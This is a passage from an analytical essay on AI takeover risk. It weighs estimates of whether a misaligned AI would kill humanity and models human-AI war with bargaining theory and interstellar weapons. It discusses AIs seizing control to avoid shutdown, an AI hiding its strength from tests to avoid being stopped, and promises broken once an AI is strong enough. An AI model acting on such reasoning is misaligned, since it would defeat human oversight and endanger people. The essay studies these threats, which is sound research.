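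Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Soares in a comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*. He agreed that an AI takeover could easily kill billions of people, but thought Soares should have estimated how much the AI would gain. He guessed that killing everyone would increase its resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. He considered climate damage from rapid industrial growth more important and more plausible than a Dyson swarm. He guessed that keeping Earth livable would delay an AI by closer to a month than a year, but gave no calculation and said the delay depends a lot on how quickly AI and industry grow.

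An AI that spared Earth would give up the planet's matter, the sunlight that falls on it and some time. The value of each depends on how far the AI expects to spread.

| What the AI gives up | Share of what the Solar System offers | Share of what the reachable universe offers |
|---|---|---|
| Earth's matter | 1 in 447 of the planets, or 1 in 333,000 including the Sun | less than 1 in 10²⁶ |
| Earth's sunlight | 1 in 2.2 billion | about 1 in 10³⁰ |
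| One month | 1 in 60 billion | 1 in 60 billion |

The two figures for a month agree by coincidence. The Sun will shine for about another five billion years, and about one part in five billion of the reachable universe moves out of range each year. For an AI that plans to fill other galaxies, the delay is by far the largest loss from sparing Earth. The loss from a month's delay falls within Christiano's range, and the loss from a year's delay, one part in five billion, is still below the top of that range.

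His range doesn't cover an AI that cares mostly about the next few centuries. Such an AI can use only the Solar System's resources, and Earth is a much larger share of those, especially if the AI hasn't yet learned to extract matter from the Sun.

Taking Earth's matter would also come late in an expansion. Pulling the planet apart against its own gravity takes about 2.2 × 10³² joules. An industry that used 1.0 × 10¹⁶ watts, enough to warm Earth by 6 degrees, would need 700 million years to supply that energy. A complete Dyson swarm could supply it in six and a half days. So an AI would probably have to choose whether to overheat Earth well before it could dismantle it. By the time it could, it would probably gain very little from one planet's rock, and careless planning could lose it nearly all the Sun's light.

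An AI could also keep people alive without preserving Earth. Ryan Greenblatt makes this distinction in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), written for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of misaligned AI. He thinks preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of an AI's resources. Keeping people in shelters while the oceans boiled would take less, and running digital copies of their brains might take only a trillionth. If each person needed 100 tonnes of shelter, soil and machinery, eight billion people would need 8 × 10¹⁴ kilograms, or about one part in 7 billion of Earth's mass. An AI with very slight concern for people might therefore take the planet and leave them alive in conditions that few would choose.

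A month's delay matters far more if the AI has rivals. If industry doubles every year, an AI that waits a month will have about 6% less industry than one that doesn't. If industry doubles every month, it will have half as much. Christiano thinks this kind of conflict among AIs is the most likely reason for people to die after a takeover, because a delay of a few days can determine which AI gets most of the resources, though it barely changes the total.

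Impatience has a similar effect. Greenblatt says that slight concern might not save people after an AI takeover if a month's delay reduces the value of the outcome to the AI by much more than one part in a million. Even an AI that valued things 1% less for each year it had to wait, a modest rate for a human investor, would lose about one part in 1,200 over a month. Greenblatt adds that impatient AIs would be less keen to take over and more willing to make deals with people.

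### Estimates of how many people would die

Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover kills billions of people at about 50%, rather than the 99% he associated with Soares. Besides conflict among AIs, he worried that a fairly weak AI might kill people to win, or carry out threats to make them give in. An AI might also have aims beyond gaining resources, such as turning Earth in particular into a data centre. He thought each of these more likely than an AI that doesn't care about people and kills them for the resources they use.

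Soares answered that he doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive lead. He also said that his post dealt only with a completely indifferent AI. Carl Shulman, another researcher who studies the long-term effects of AI, objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will die than about who gets distant galaxies. He argued that nobody should tell them death is nearly certain if it is only about as likely as not.

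Greenblatt estimated that, if misaligned AIs take over, about half of all people alive would die on average and humanity would have a 25% chance of going extinct. He calls his notes low-effort, but he breaks the total down by cause:

- Industrial expansion has a 25% chance of killing a large share of people, including a 15% chance of killing everyone.
- An AI that actively wants to kill people, or to change them so much that it amounts to killing them, adds an 8% chance of mass death, including 4% for extinction.
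- If industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction, the takeover itself would kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone.

The three chances of extinction add up to about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds another 26% and brings the expected death toll to roughly half of humanity.

His estimate for industrial expansion starts from two guesses. He gives an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives a 68% chance that the motive exists and is enough, which he rounds to 70%. He then adjusts for the chance that the AI cares much more than that, or doesn't want to expand quickly. In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he later raised the chance that industrial expansion kills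 most people to about 35%, and put the chance of something close to extinction at 25%.

In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, Soares and Yudkowsky say that by far the most likely outcome is that an AI consumes Earth for resources and wipes out humanity. They don't claim to be certain, and compare their book's title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison.

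None of these percentages comes from data. Greenblatt accepts that an AI with all the power and no motive at all to keep people alive would kill them, probably as a by-product of industry. His disagreement with Soares and Yudkowsky is almost entirely about how likely an AI is to care slightly about people, and whether that would be enough to keep them alive.

### What slight concern would have to mean

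A reader of Greenblatt's notes objected that caring slightly about something doesn't mean giving it a small share of your resources. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their money on apples. Similarly, an AI could prefer a world with people to an otherwise identical world without them, but still prefer gaining an extra galaxy to keeping the people.

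Delaying expansion by a month would mean losing one part in 60 billion of the reachable universe. That is about a quarter of a galaxy, or some 25 billion stars, which comes to three stars for each of the eight billion people alive. An AI that adds up the value of everything it could own will wait the month only if it values each living person more than three stars.

Another reader, commenting on the version on Redwood Research's site, described an AI that counts each person it kills as a loss of 1 and each star it can use as a gain of 1,000, and thought this AI would slow its expansion to keep people alive. But at those values, eight billion lives are worth only eight million stars, and an AI that lost 25 billion stars a month by waiting would lose that many in 14 minutes. The same reader put the chance that an AI would care about people even a little at no more than 10 to 15%, compared with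 Greenblatt's 85%.

Greenblatt replied that he means a different kind of concern, held by an AI that would spend a billionth of its resources on keeping people alive however rich it became, or by one that respects the wishes of beings who already exist. The number of stars given up hardly matters to such an AI. He points out that even people who try to do the most good overall probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

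Soares and Yudkowsky doubt that even a reserved share of resources would be spent in a way that left people living as they would choose. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they suppose an AI does spend a millionth or a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish until someone wished for humanity to end. It might count worms as people and build a paradise for them, or edit people to suit its other tastes, as humans might edit the cruelty out of nature if they could. They think the AI would have to care about very precisely the right thing to avoid such outcomes, however much it spent.

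I find this argument more convincing as a case against a good future than as a case for extinction. In many of its examples people survive, and in some they are better off than they would be in a world that had no place for them. "Don't kill the people who are already here" is also an easier target than everything people value, because an AI can obey it without working out what would make those people's lives go well.

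So the outcome depends mainly on whether an AI treats the survival of living people as a limit on what it may do, or as one good to weigh against gaining more stars. Even weak concern for people could save them at any of the losses in the table if it works as a limit, whereas much stronger concern that is weighed against stars might not give them another hour. An AI trained on human writing and punished for harming people might well learn such a limit. Soares and Yudkowsky mostly expect the limit to disappear once the AI begins to examine and rewrite itself, and the behaviour of AIs that can't yet do so is weak evidence either way.

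## The case that war would come from fear of the other side's growing power

An AI that did not want Earth and a human government that did not want space could still go to war if they were within reach of each other and one feared what the other could do once it grew stronger. Totschnig (2023), in *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that writers on AI risk have concentrated on AIs that pursue an assigned goal in harmful ways, and have neglected the possibility that an AI would attack people because it saw them as a threat to its existence.

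### Why most disputes could end in a deal

The usual starting point for explaining such wars is *Rationalist Explanations for War*, by the political scientist James Fearon (1995). Fearon begins with the fact that war destroys things both sides want. Some division of the prize should therefore leave each side better off than fighting would, and a theory of war has to explain why the two sides don't agree to it.

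Let the whole prize be worth 1, and let p be the chance that side A would win a war and take all of it. War costs A an amount c_A and costs B an amount c_B. Fighting is then worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. Both prefer a deal to war if A's share, x, satisfies

p − c_A < x < p + c_B.

Fearon uses "bargaining range" to mean the set of peaceful splits that both sides prefer to war. Its width is c_A + c_B, where c_A and c_B are what each side would lose by fighting, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. In his example, two people can divide $100 peacefully, or each pay $20 to fight for all of it with even odds. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each of them, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

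The formula measures the costs of war relative to the value of winning. If an AI had little to gain from conquering Earth, even a small war would have high relative costs, so the bargaining range would be wide. This is a more exact version of Schmidhuber's argument that AIs with better prospects elsewhere would leave people alone.

The result assumes that each side prefers a guaranteed half of the resources to an even chance of getting everything or nothing. An AI whose goal required more than half of all resources might prefer the gamble. The sides must also be able to divide the prize, which is easy with asteroids and sunlight but hard with a throne. Two claimants to a throne could toss a coin for it and avoid a war, but the loser could refuse to accept the outcome. Powell (2006) concludes that indivisible prizes are a form of commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to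 war fails because nothing can bind one side to keep it later.

### Disagreement about who would win

Fearon's other main cause of war is hidden information. If both people in the $100 example are certain they would win, each expects $80 from fighting, and no split can satisfy both. They could tell each other how strong they are, but each has a reason to exaggerate.

Fearon illustrates this with Japan and Russia, which went to war over Korea and Manchuria in 1904. Russia refused to make real concessions because it thought Japan wouldn't dare to attack. Japan knew much more than Russia about how good the Japanese army was. But Russia had no reason to believe a boast from Japan, and if Japan had explained its war plan, the plan would have been less likely to work.

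In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein expects this problem to be unusually bad between humans and AIs. He considers AIs whose goals conflict with ours and whose power is roughly comparable, because a far stronger AI would have little reason to bargain. Nobody can convert a score on an AI test into the odds of winning a war. Humans and AIs have no past wars to learn from, and biological and chemical weapons might not affect software.

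Suppose humans put their chance of winning at 0.9, the AIs put their own at 0.5, and each side would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize by fighting. Humans will want at least 0.8 of the prize and the AIs at least 0.4. These shares add up to 1.2, so no split would satisfy both sides.

Goldstein admits that two sides won't necessarily disagree about an outcome that is hard to predict, since both may be equally unsure. But he argues that AIs and humans may analyse the same facts differently, and that human leaders may not believe an AI could be a serious opponent. The second reason seems stronger, because people have often underestimated AI. An AI could correct this mistake by showing its strength, but that might convince humans that they had to act quickly.

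### A deal that cannot last

Suppose humans would have a 0.7 chance of winning a war against AIs today, but only a 0.05 chance once the AIs had built more industry and weapons. War at either time would do each side damage worth 0.1 of the prize.

Fighting today is worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to humans and 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to the AIs. Both would be better off with any lasting deal that gave humans between 0.6 and 0.8. Later, fighting would be worth 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85 to the AIs, so they would concede at most 0.15.

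Humans who foresee this will attack, because fighting now gives them 0.6 and waiting gives them at most 0.15. Both sides would do better with a permanent 70 to 30 split, which would give humans 0.7 instead of 0.6 and the AIs 0.3 instead of 0.2. The AIs would gladly promise such a split today, but they would have no reason to keep the promise once they were strong enough to take more.

Let p₁ and p₂ be humans' chances of winning now and later, and c_H and c_A the costs of war to humans and AIs. Even the most generous deal that the AIs would accept later is worse for humans than fighting now if

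p₁ − p₂ > c_H + c_A.

In the example, humans' chance of winning falls by 0.65, while the two sides' combined losses from war are only 0.2. If each side instead lost 0.4 in a war with nuclear or biological weapons, fighting now would be worth 0.3 to humans, and the AIs might later concede as much as 0.45. Humans could then wait, though they would be relying on the AIs not to drive a hard bargain.

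The AIs could also let humans have everything until the balance of power shifted. Let v be the share of the prize's total value that humans expect to enjoy before then. Humans would accept if v + 0.15(1 − v) were at least 0.6, which requires v to be at least 0.53. If they value each year 3% less than the one before, they would need to keep everything for about 25 years to reach that share. AIs that grew slowly might therefore be able to prevent war this way, but AIs that overtook humanity within five years could not.

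Fearon's own version is harsher, because the stronger side makes all the demands and leaves the weaker only what it could get by fighting. Let r₁ and r₂ be the rising side's chances of winning now and later, and let δ be the value of a benefit in the next period compared with the same benefit now. The declining side, B, attacks if

δr₂ − r₁ > c_B(1 − δ)².

Here c_B is measured relative to the value of holding the prize for one period. If B cares about the future almost as much as the present, δ is close to 1 and the right-hand side is close to zero. Nearly any lasting rise in the other side's power is then enough to cause a war. A civilisation that plans for millions of years would have a δ this high. Patience can therefore make a declining power more dangerous, even though it can make an AI treat people better in Thompson's model.

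In Fearon's account, the declining side fights because it dislikes the peace it would have to accept later, whether or not it expects an attack. For example, humans might go to war to avoid losing most of their land, even if they were confident that AIs would let them live.

The historical evidence for preventive wars is mixed. Fearon quotes the historian A.J.P. Taylor, who thought that every war between the Great Powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. But Fearon doubts that fear of Russia's growth was enough to cause the First World War, since German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would back down. He thinks this fear made them more willing to risk war. Britain didn't attack the United States when the American economy overtook its own. Goldstein notes that a rising power has less reason to demand changes if it is content with existing arrangements, perhaps because it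 profits from trade.

AIs might gain power much faster than any country has. Goldstein points out that their abilities improve with more data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and that AIs may increasingly improve themselves. A sudden change leaves the declining side little time to find allies or negotiate. Some obvious compromises would also shift the balance of power. Accepting an off switch would weaken AIs in every later negotiation, and letting AIs improve themselves would do the same to humans.

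Fear of a rival's growing power could also lead human governments to war. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's theory to states racing to build superintelligence and finds a significant risk that one would attack before another succeeded. This could happen even if all the states expected the AI to obey its makers.

### When the prize includes space

Suppose the AIs will later control the whole Solar System and value it for its sunlight. Earth's share of the prize, s, is then one part in 2.2 billion. If the AIs were still willing to concede 0.15 of the prize, they could give humans as much sunlight as 330 million Earths receive. They would give up almost nothing by letting humans keep one Earth. If they would still lose a tenth of everything they had in a war, avoiding it would save them about 220 million times what Earth was worth to them.

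But the AIs' losses from a war probably wouldn't grow with the prize, because humans living only on Earth couldn't destroy a tenth of a Dyson swarm. As in the earlier calculation, self-interest would make the AIs leave Earth alone only if q, the fraction of their wealth they would expect to lose by attacking, were greater than s. As the AIs expanded, they would give up relatively less by leaving Earth alone, but humans would also be less able to punish them for taking it, and nothing in the deal itself would make the AIs keep to it.

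This changes the decision humans face today. Most people care far more about Earth than about distant stars, so suppose safely keeping Earth is worth 0.9 of the whole prize to them. If the AIs keep their promise with probability k, and humans otherwise get nothing, peace is better than fighting when 0.9k > p₁ − c_H.

| Humans' chance of winning now | Confidence needed if war costs them 0.1 | Confidence needed if war costs them 0.4 |
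|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 89% | 56% |
| 0.7 | 67% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 11% |
| 0.3 | 22% | 0% |

In the earlier example, no deal that the AIs would accept later could satisfy humans. If the example includes space, a deal is possible as long as humans are at least 67% confident that the AIs will keep it. Humans are most likely to attack while they are still strong, because that is when they have the most to lose by trusting the AIs. If their chance of winning had fallen to 0.3, even a rather doubtful promise would be better for them than war.

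### Three models of what an AI would do

Some recent papers model the AI's side of this decision. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, considers an AI that earns a reward of 1 in each period until humans switch it off, which they do with probability h per period. The AI values each period's reward at γ times that of the period before. It can keep cooperating, or pay a cost C to seize control and remove the danger. The two choices are worth

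cooperating: 1 / (1 − γ(1 − h))

taking over: γ / (1 − γ) − C.

With γ = 0.99 and h = 0.01, cooperating is worth 50.25 and taking over is worth 99 − C, where C is what the AI loses by taking over, measured in periods of reward. The AI therefore takes over if C is less than 48.75. In this model, an aligned AI counts harming people as such a large loss that a takeover is never worthwhile. Saklakov also reports that if an AI would lose nothing by taking over, no stable peace exists, because humans who understood this would try to shut it down first.

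The model's results depend heavily on its assumption that every takeover succeeds. If a failed attempt ended with the AI switched off, even a takeover without losses would need a 51% chance of success to be worth attempting, and one that involved a loss of 10 would need 61%. A less patient AI, with γ = 0.9, would prefer to cooperate, because cooperating is worth 9.2 and a takeover without losses only 9. Part of the danger also comes from the humans' own threat to shut the AI down. If they could credibly reduce the chance of a shutdown from 1% to 0.1% per period, the largest loss the AI would accept to take over would fall from 48.75 to about 8.

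In Saklakov's model, the AI cannot leave. If it could escape the danger of a shutdown by moving into space, at a loss of L, leaving would be worth 99 − L with the original figures. That is better than a takeover if L is less than C, and better than cooperating if L is less than 48.75, so the AI would leave only if L were below both. Unclaimed space could then prevent a war, but only if humans let the AI go and couldn't reach it afterwards.

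Thompson's basic model gives a misaligned AI a choice between trade and theft. In this model, unlike his cases discussed earlier, humans can punish the AI. The AI wants zinc that humans own. It would most like to steal the zinc and go unpunished, but it would rather pay for it than be caught and punished. Humans will punish a theft only if doing so leaves them better off than letting it go.

Suppose humans would lose 10 units of value if the AI stole the zinc, but only 6 if they recovered it and punished the AI. They would punish a theft, so the AI pays for the zinc. If the AI grows strong enough that punishing it would lose them 12, they would let the theft go, so the AI steals. Thompson takes the balance of power as given in each case and asks how the AI would behave. But a government that saw its losses from punishing the AI rising from 6 towards 12 might attack before they reached 10,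 so incentives that keep the peace at any one moment may fail when both sides look ahead.

The most pessimistic of these papers about trade is by Aydin Mohseni. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, asks when both sides would be better off together than apart. An AI and humans divide one unit of resources. Humans need a share x_h to be as well off as they were before AI, and the AI can produce a fraction θ of its full output without them. If the AI doesn't care about people and they can't hurt it, trade can leave them better off than before only while

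θ < 1 − x_h.

Humans must also receive enough to keep their workers and institutions going. Suppose AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, so that x_h is 0.1. A good deal is then possible until the AI can produce 90% of its output alone. Even before that point, a good deal isn't guaranteed, because an AI with most of the bargaining power could give people just enough to keep them working. Once θ reaches 1, humans are safe only if they could destroy more than a share x_h of what the AI produces, which is the same test as comparing q and s above.

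Mohseni then calculates how much a fully independent AI must care about people. Let α be the weight it gives to human welfare, with the rest going to its own output, and let κ be its output per unit of resources. Then α must be at least

κx_h / (κx_h + 0.63),

where 0.63 is human welfare before AI. With x_h = 0.1, the minimum is 14% when κ is 1, 61% when it is 10, and 94% when it is 100. These percentages depend on the units used for welfare and output, so the trend matters more than the figures. The trend also depends on human needs shrinking more slowly than the AI's productivity grows. Moving into space need not make things worse. If the AI has a hundred times as many resources but uses each no better, the share humans need falls by a factor of a hundred, and it gives up the same output as before to spare Earth.

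In Mohseni's version of the commitment problem, humans can halt the AI's development before it becomes independent. They do so whenever they expect a worse deal afterwards, even if both sides could have gained by continuing. If the AI can commit in advance to giving humans a share later, they no longer halt development that would benefit both sides.

Humans also need to know when to stop an AI. A capable AI that expects to be stopped has a reason to appear weak, even if it is aligned. If continuing is worth V to the AI and tests detect pretence with probability η, it will accept any loss smaller than (1 − η)V to hide its strength. If the tests have a 30% chance of detecting the pretence, it would give up as much as 70% of the value of continuing. Humans could therefore fear a growing AI without being able to measure its growth, and might attack a weak one by mistake.

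Mohseni assumes that AIs will come to depend less on people and become harder for people to hurt. He also accepts that an AI that could get everything it wanted without taking anything from humans would leave them no worse off. His results predict bad deals more directly than wars, but in Fearon's theory the prospect of a bad deal is enough to start a war.

### Would AIs respect human property?

A more hopeful argument is that AIs would have their own reasons to keep promises. There would probably be many of them with different aims, and each would want to keep what it owned. If they seized human property, they would weaken the rules that protected them from one another. They could become much richer than people by working and investing, without risking war. Mohseni reports that the economist Robin Hanson thinks humans could live on income from what they own if everyone accepted the same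 law.

Suppose humans own a share h of all property and the AIs own the rest. Taking the humans' share would raise the AIs' wealth from 1 − h to 1, but suppose it would also create a chance ε that they later lose everything to other AIs. The theft is worthwhile only if 1 − ε is greater than 1 − h, so the AIs will respect human property if ε is greater than h.

Once the AIs have spread through the Solar System and humans own only Earth, the human share, h, might be one part in 2.2 billion, and almost any damage to the legal system would outweigh the gain from taking it. If humans own half of everything, theft is worthwhile for the AIs unless it carries at least a 50% risk of ruin. Property rights therefore protect humans least when they still own a large share, though at first humans could also defend it by force. The most dangerous time would be when AIs could win a war but humans still owned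 most of the world's wealth.

The AIs might also agree to respect each other's property and nobody else's. European settlers in America enforced one another's titles to land taken from Native Americans, and this did little to weaken property law among the settlers. If AIs could make the same distinction, ε would be close to zero. But AIs may expect newer ones to make them obsolete, and so might want a rule that protects owners who can no longer compete, just as young workers support pensions because they expect to grow old.

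Even years of lawful behaviour would be weak evidence that the AIs would obey the law later, because an AI that intended to break it once that was safe would behave the same way until then as one that intended to obey it permanently.

### Outposts and the first strike

A first strike is an attack meant to cripple the other side before it can act. Fearon compares the problem to that of two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Let p_f be side A's chance of winning if it strikes first, and p_s its chance if it strikes second. No peaceful division is stable if

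p_f − p_s > c_A + c_B.

Suppose Earth and an AI base on the Moon each had a 90% chance of winning a war by striking first, and fighting would lose each side the equivalent of 10% of the prize. A surprise attack would then be worth 80% of the prize to either side (90% minus 10%). Each would need at least that share for peace to be as good, but two such shares add up to 160%.

Outposts could solve this problem. If both sides had bases that an attacker couldn't destroy in time, striking first might give a 55% chance of winning instead of 90%, and striking second would give 45%. Any division that gave each side between 45% and 55% would then be stable.

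A few outposts can make it very unlikely that an attack destroys a whole civilisation. If an attack has a 50% chance of destroying each outpost, independently of the others, the chance of losing all of them is 3% with five outposts and 0.1% with ten. But outposts that run the same software might all fail together, so a civilisation of AIs that are copies of one another could be more fragile than these figures suggest.

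An outpost deters attack only if it can strike back. One that merely survives could make its owner more aggressive. An AI with a safe copy of itself on a distant asteroid would lose less in a war on Earth, and smaller expected losses narrow the range of settlements that both sides would prefer to war. Outposts help prevent war only if they increase an attacker's losses by more than they reduce their owner's.

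The most dangerous time is before the first outpost works. If humans had a 0.7 probability of defeating the AIs before it was ready and 0.05 afterwards, they would face the choice in the worked example, and they could see the deadline approaching. The AIs could build in secret, but a hidden outpost can't deter an attack until they reveal it, and rumours of one might lead humans to attack at once. If both sides built outposts at the same pace, neither side's chances of winning would fall much, so neither would have a strong reason to strike early.

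A rival might also try to block launches without starting a full war, for instance by filling orbits around Earth with debris. The post *Could space debris block access to outer space?* concludes that this matters much less than its author first thought, though other ways of stopping launches may work better. A blockade would have to come early, because AIs that already had factories in space wouldn't need many launches from Earth.

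Fearon is cautious about how often fear of a surprise attack causes war by itself. In July 1914, many leaders believed that striking first was a great advantage, but they had been at peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks the advantage of striking first mostly leaves less room for a deal when something else goes wrong. A new outpost differs from the weapons of 1914 because it would change the balance of power while it was being built.

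### Agreements to divide space

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, describes a way for groups with different values to share the universe. People with ordinary moral views could fill the Milky Way, which would be plenty for them. A smaller group that wanted to create as much happiness as possible could have the other reachable galaxies, giving up only one of about 20 billion. Humans and AIs could make a similar agreement if humans cared mostly about Earth and the AIs didn't mind where their resources were.

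Two civilisations that each want every galaxy have much less to gain from such a trade. Forethought considers compromise especially unlikely to help when both sides value each extra unit of resources as much as the last. They could still avoid the losses of a war by dividing the galaxies, but one side could only get a larger share by leaving less for the other. Moorhouse and MacAskill also worry about extortion. One side could demand part of the other's share by threatening to create things the other hated.

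A peace treaty that gave Earth to humans and everything else to AIs would have a serious flaw. Territory that supplies energy and metal also supplies military power, and the AIs would get nearly all of it. Fearon describes how Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands in 1939, partly because the Finns believed that Stalin would use the advantage to demand more, and war followed. Humans who signed away the Moon, the asteroids and almost all the Sun's light would give up far more of their ability to resist than the Finns were asked to.

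A safer treaty would keep the balance of power steady. In eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Europe, states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make matching gains, which reduced the rivals' reasons to attack. Humans and AIs could each take half of the asteroids, for example, and settle nothing further until both were ready. This works only if they grow at similar speeds. If the two started with equal industry, but AI industry doubled every year and human industry every two years, AI industry would be 32 times as large after a decade.

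Clear borders would help limit any fighting that broke out. Goldstein compares the choice between limited and total war to a game in which each side wants to hold back only if the other does. In his example, both get 0.4 if they hold back and 0.1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side will therefore hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

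Human armies signal where they will stop by using boundaries both sides recognise, such as coastlines and the distinction between soldiers and civilians. AIs may have no civilians, and their data centres may be inside human cities. Goldstein suggests giving AIs a territory of their own, such as Antarctica. The Moon would have an even clearer border, and an attack on machines there needn't kill anyone on Earth. But the Moon would also give the AIs a much better base for expansion than Antarctica would.

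AIs would need promises from humans too, because they would be vulnerable while humans were still stronger. Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib propose giving AIs rights to own property and make contracts, so that an AI that kept its side of a bargain could expect payment. Goldstein also suggests letting AIs take part in democratic government. Such rights would be credible only if courts upheld them against companies and governments that wanted to take them away. The rights would also do little to restrain the most capable AIs, which Salib and Goldstein acknowledge may not need anything from people.

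An AI could make its promise more credible by giving humans something valuable to hold as a bond. Thompson mentions losing such a bond as one possible penalty for theft. If humans had a 50% chance of detecting a breach in time to confiscate the bond, it would have to be worth at least twice what the AI would gain. For an AI that already had the rest of the Sun's light and wanted Earth's, such a bond would be less than a billionth of its wealth. The AI could easily put up a bond that size, but if it were strong enough to take Earth, it could probably take back the bond too.

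Forethought expects superintelligence to make "iron-clad contracts" possible, which would remove this difficulty if Forethought is right. Mohseni objects to such proposals because somebody has to enforce the contract after humans have lost their power. If another AI enforces it, humans depend on that AI's goals. If the AI that made the promise has a built-in limit it can't remove, that limit is itself a form of alignment. He recommends building these enforcement mechanisms while humans can still halt the AI's development, because the AI would have far more say over the terms of any built later.

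## The case that settled space would stay at peace

Two civilisations can stay at peace without an enforceable contract if neither could gain by attacking the other. In a November 2025 essay, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that this would usually be the case once galaxies are fully settled. He imagines a war between two civilisations, one owning the whole Milky Way and the other all of Andromeda, with similar resources and with technology at the limits of known physics. He concludes that a prepared defender would need far less energy than its attacker, and that the attacker would probably lose more in the war than the other galaxy was worth. Rob Wiblin presents the same argument in a 2026 video for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives careers advice.

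Millidge says he isn't a physicist and may have some details wrong. Several of his numbers are wrong, one by a factor of more than ten thousand, so his conclusion needs to be checked using better numbers.

### Lasers

In the war Millidge describes, the attacker surrounds its stars with Dyson swarms to power huge arrays of lasers. The lasers in each array fire in step, so their light combines into one narrow beam. Almost nothing between the galaxies would absorb it. The target gets no warning, because no signal can travel faster than the beam.

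Millidge's attacker focuses 10³⁵ watts, the output of 250 million Suns, on a spot a few hundred kilometres in radius. He says this would vaporise Earth in ten microseconds, and Wiblin says a few microseconds. But by the earlier figure for the energy needed to pull Earth apart, the beam would need

2.2 × 10³² / 10³⁵ = 0.0022 seconds,

or about two milliseconds. The correction favours the defender, but nobody could do anything useful with the extra time. An attacker that used all the starlight in a galaxy like ours would in fact need only about five microseconds.

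Millidge's larger mistake concerns the size of the array. All beams spread as they travel, and *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* (2026) gives the standard formula for how much. If the array has diameter D and the light has wavelength λ, the radius of the spot at distance L is

r = 1.22 λL / D.

Andromeda is 2.4 × 10²² metres away. Focusing light with a wavelength of one micrometre onto a spot there 300 km in radius requires an array about 10¹¹ metres across, or two-thirds of the distance from Earth to the Sun. Millidge thought a few thousand kilometres would be enough. However, he correctly says that seeing details one kilometre wide in Andromeda would take a network of telescopes about 100 times as wide as the distance from Earth to the Sun, which is what the same formula gives for visible light.

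*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous critique of his essay, also points out the mistake but overcorrects. It gives the necessary array size as 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ metres, at least a thousand times what its own formula gives for a spot of this size.

A larger array is harder to build, so this correction helps the defender too, though not by much if the target is a planet. A Dyson swarm as far from its star as Earth is from the Sun would be 3 × 10¹¹ metres across, wide enough for the full array. Its owners would have to keep the lasers aligned to within a fraction of a micrometre across that whole width. But an array only 5,000 km across could also destroy Earth. Its beam would spread to a radius of 5.8 million km, and Earth would intercept about one part in 830,000 of the light, which at a beam power of 10³⁵ watts would be enough to tear the planet apart in half an hour.

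According to the critique, lasers around different stars could never fire in step, because timing signals can't travel faster than light. But the attacker could set a schedule long in advance, and the light wouldn't have to combine into a single beam. Each star's array could aim at the same place.

Aiming is much harder than delivering the power. The attacker sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive, so the aim relies on information that is five million years old when the beam lands. Stars move predictably enough for this to work. If the attacker knew a star's sideways speed to within a millimetre per second, its prediction of the star's position would be off by at most about the distance from Earth to the Sun. A beam wide enough to cover that error would take about two weeks to tear Earth apart but would kill everyone on it almost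 at once.

A habitat, meaning a free-flying settlement in space, can change course. Suppose one changes its speed by 30 metres per second, about the speed of a car on a motorway, just after the light that the attacker will see has left it. Five million years later, it could be anywhere within

30 × 1.6 × 10¹⁴ = 4.7 × 10¹⁵ metres

of where the attacker expects it, which is half a light-year. If the attacker spread 10³⁵ watts over a circle that wide, the habitat would receive 1,400 watts per square metre, about the same as sunlight near Earth.

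The attacker could instead concentrate the beam and search the circle piece by piece. If the habitat has a shell of rock three metres thick, vaporising it takes about 8 × 10¹⁰ joules per square metre. The attacker would then need nearly two years to be sure of destroying one habitat, and nearly two billion years for a billion of them. With all the starlight in its galaxy, it could destroy all billion in about 4.5 million years. But if the habitats changed speed by 300 metres per second, the area to be searched would be a hundred times larger, and the search would take about 450 million years. Lasers are therefore devastating against planets and Dyson swarms, but a poor way to destroy a civilisation that keeps moving.

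### Relativistic kill vehicles

A relativistic kill vehicle is a projectile that moves at a large fraction of light speed and destroys by impact alone. At 90% of light speed, one gram has the energy of 28 kilotons of TNT. Unlike a laser beam, the projectile can carry sensors and small engines, so it can examine the defender's galaxy during the last tens of thousands of years of its flight, choose a target and follow it as it moves.

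It also travels more slowly than the light from its own launch, which gives the defender a warning of

L/v − L/c,

where L is the distance, v the projectile's speed and c the speed of light. From Andromeda at 90% of light speed, the flight takes 2.78 million years and the light takes 2.5 million, so the warning is about 280,000 years. Millidge and Wiblin both give 250,000, which slightly understates the defender's advantage.

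| Speed, as a share of light speed | Energy per kilogram | Warning of a launch from Andromeda | Warning of a launch from Proxima Centauri |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ joules | 2.5 million years | 4.25 years |
| 90% | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ joules | 280,000 years | 5.7 months |
| 99% | 5.5 × 10¹⁷ joules | 25,000 years | 16 days |
| 99.9% | 1.9 × 10¹⁸ joules | 2,500 years | 37 hours |

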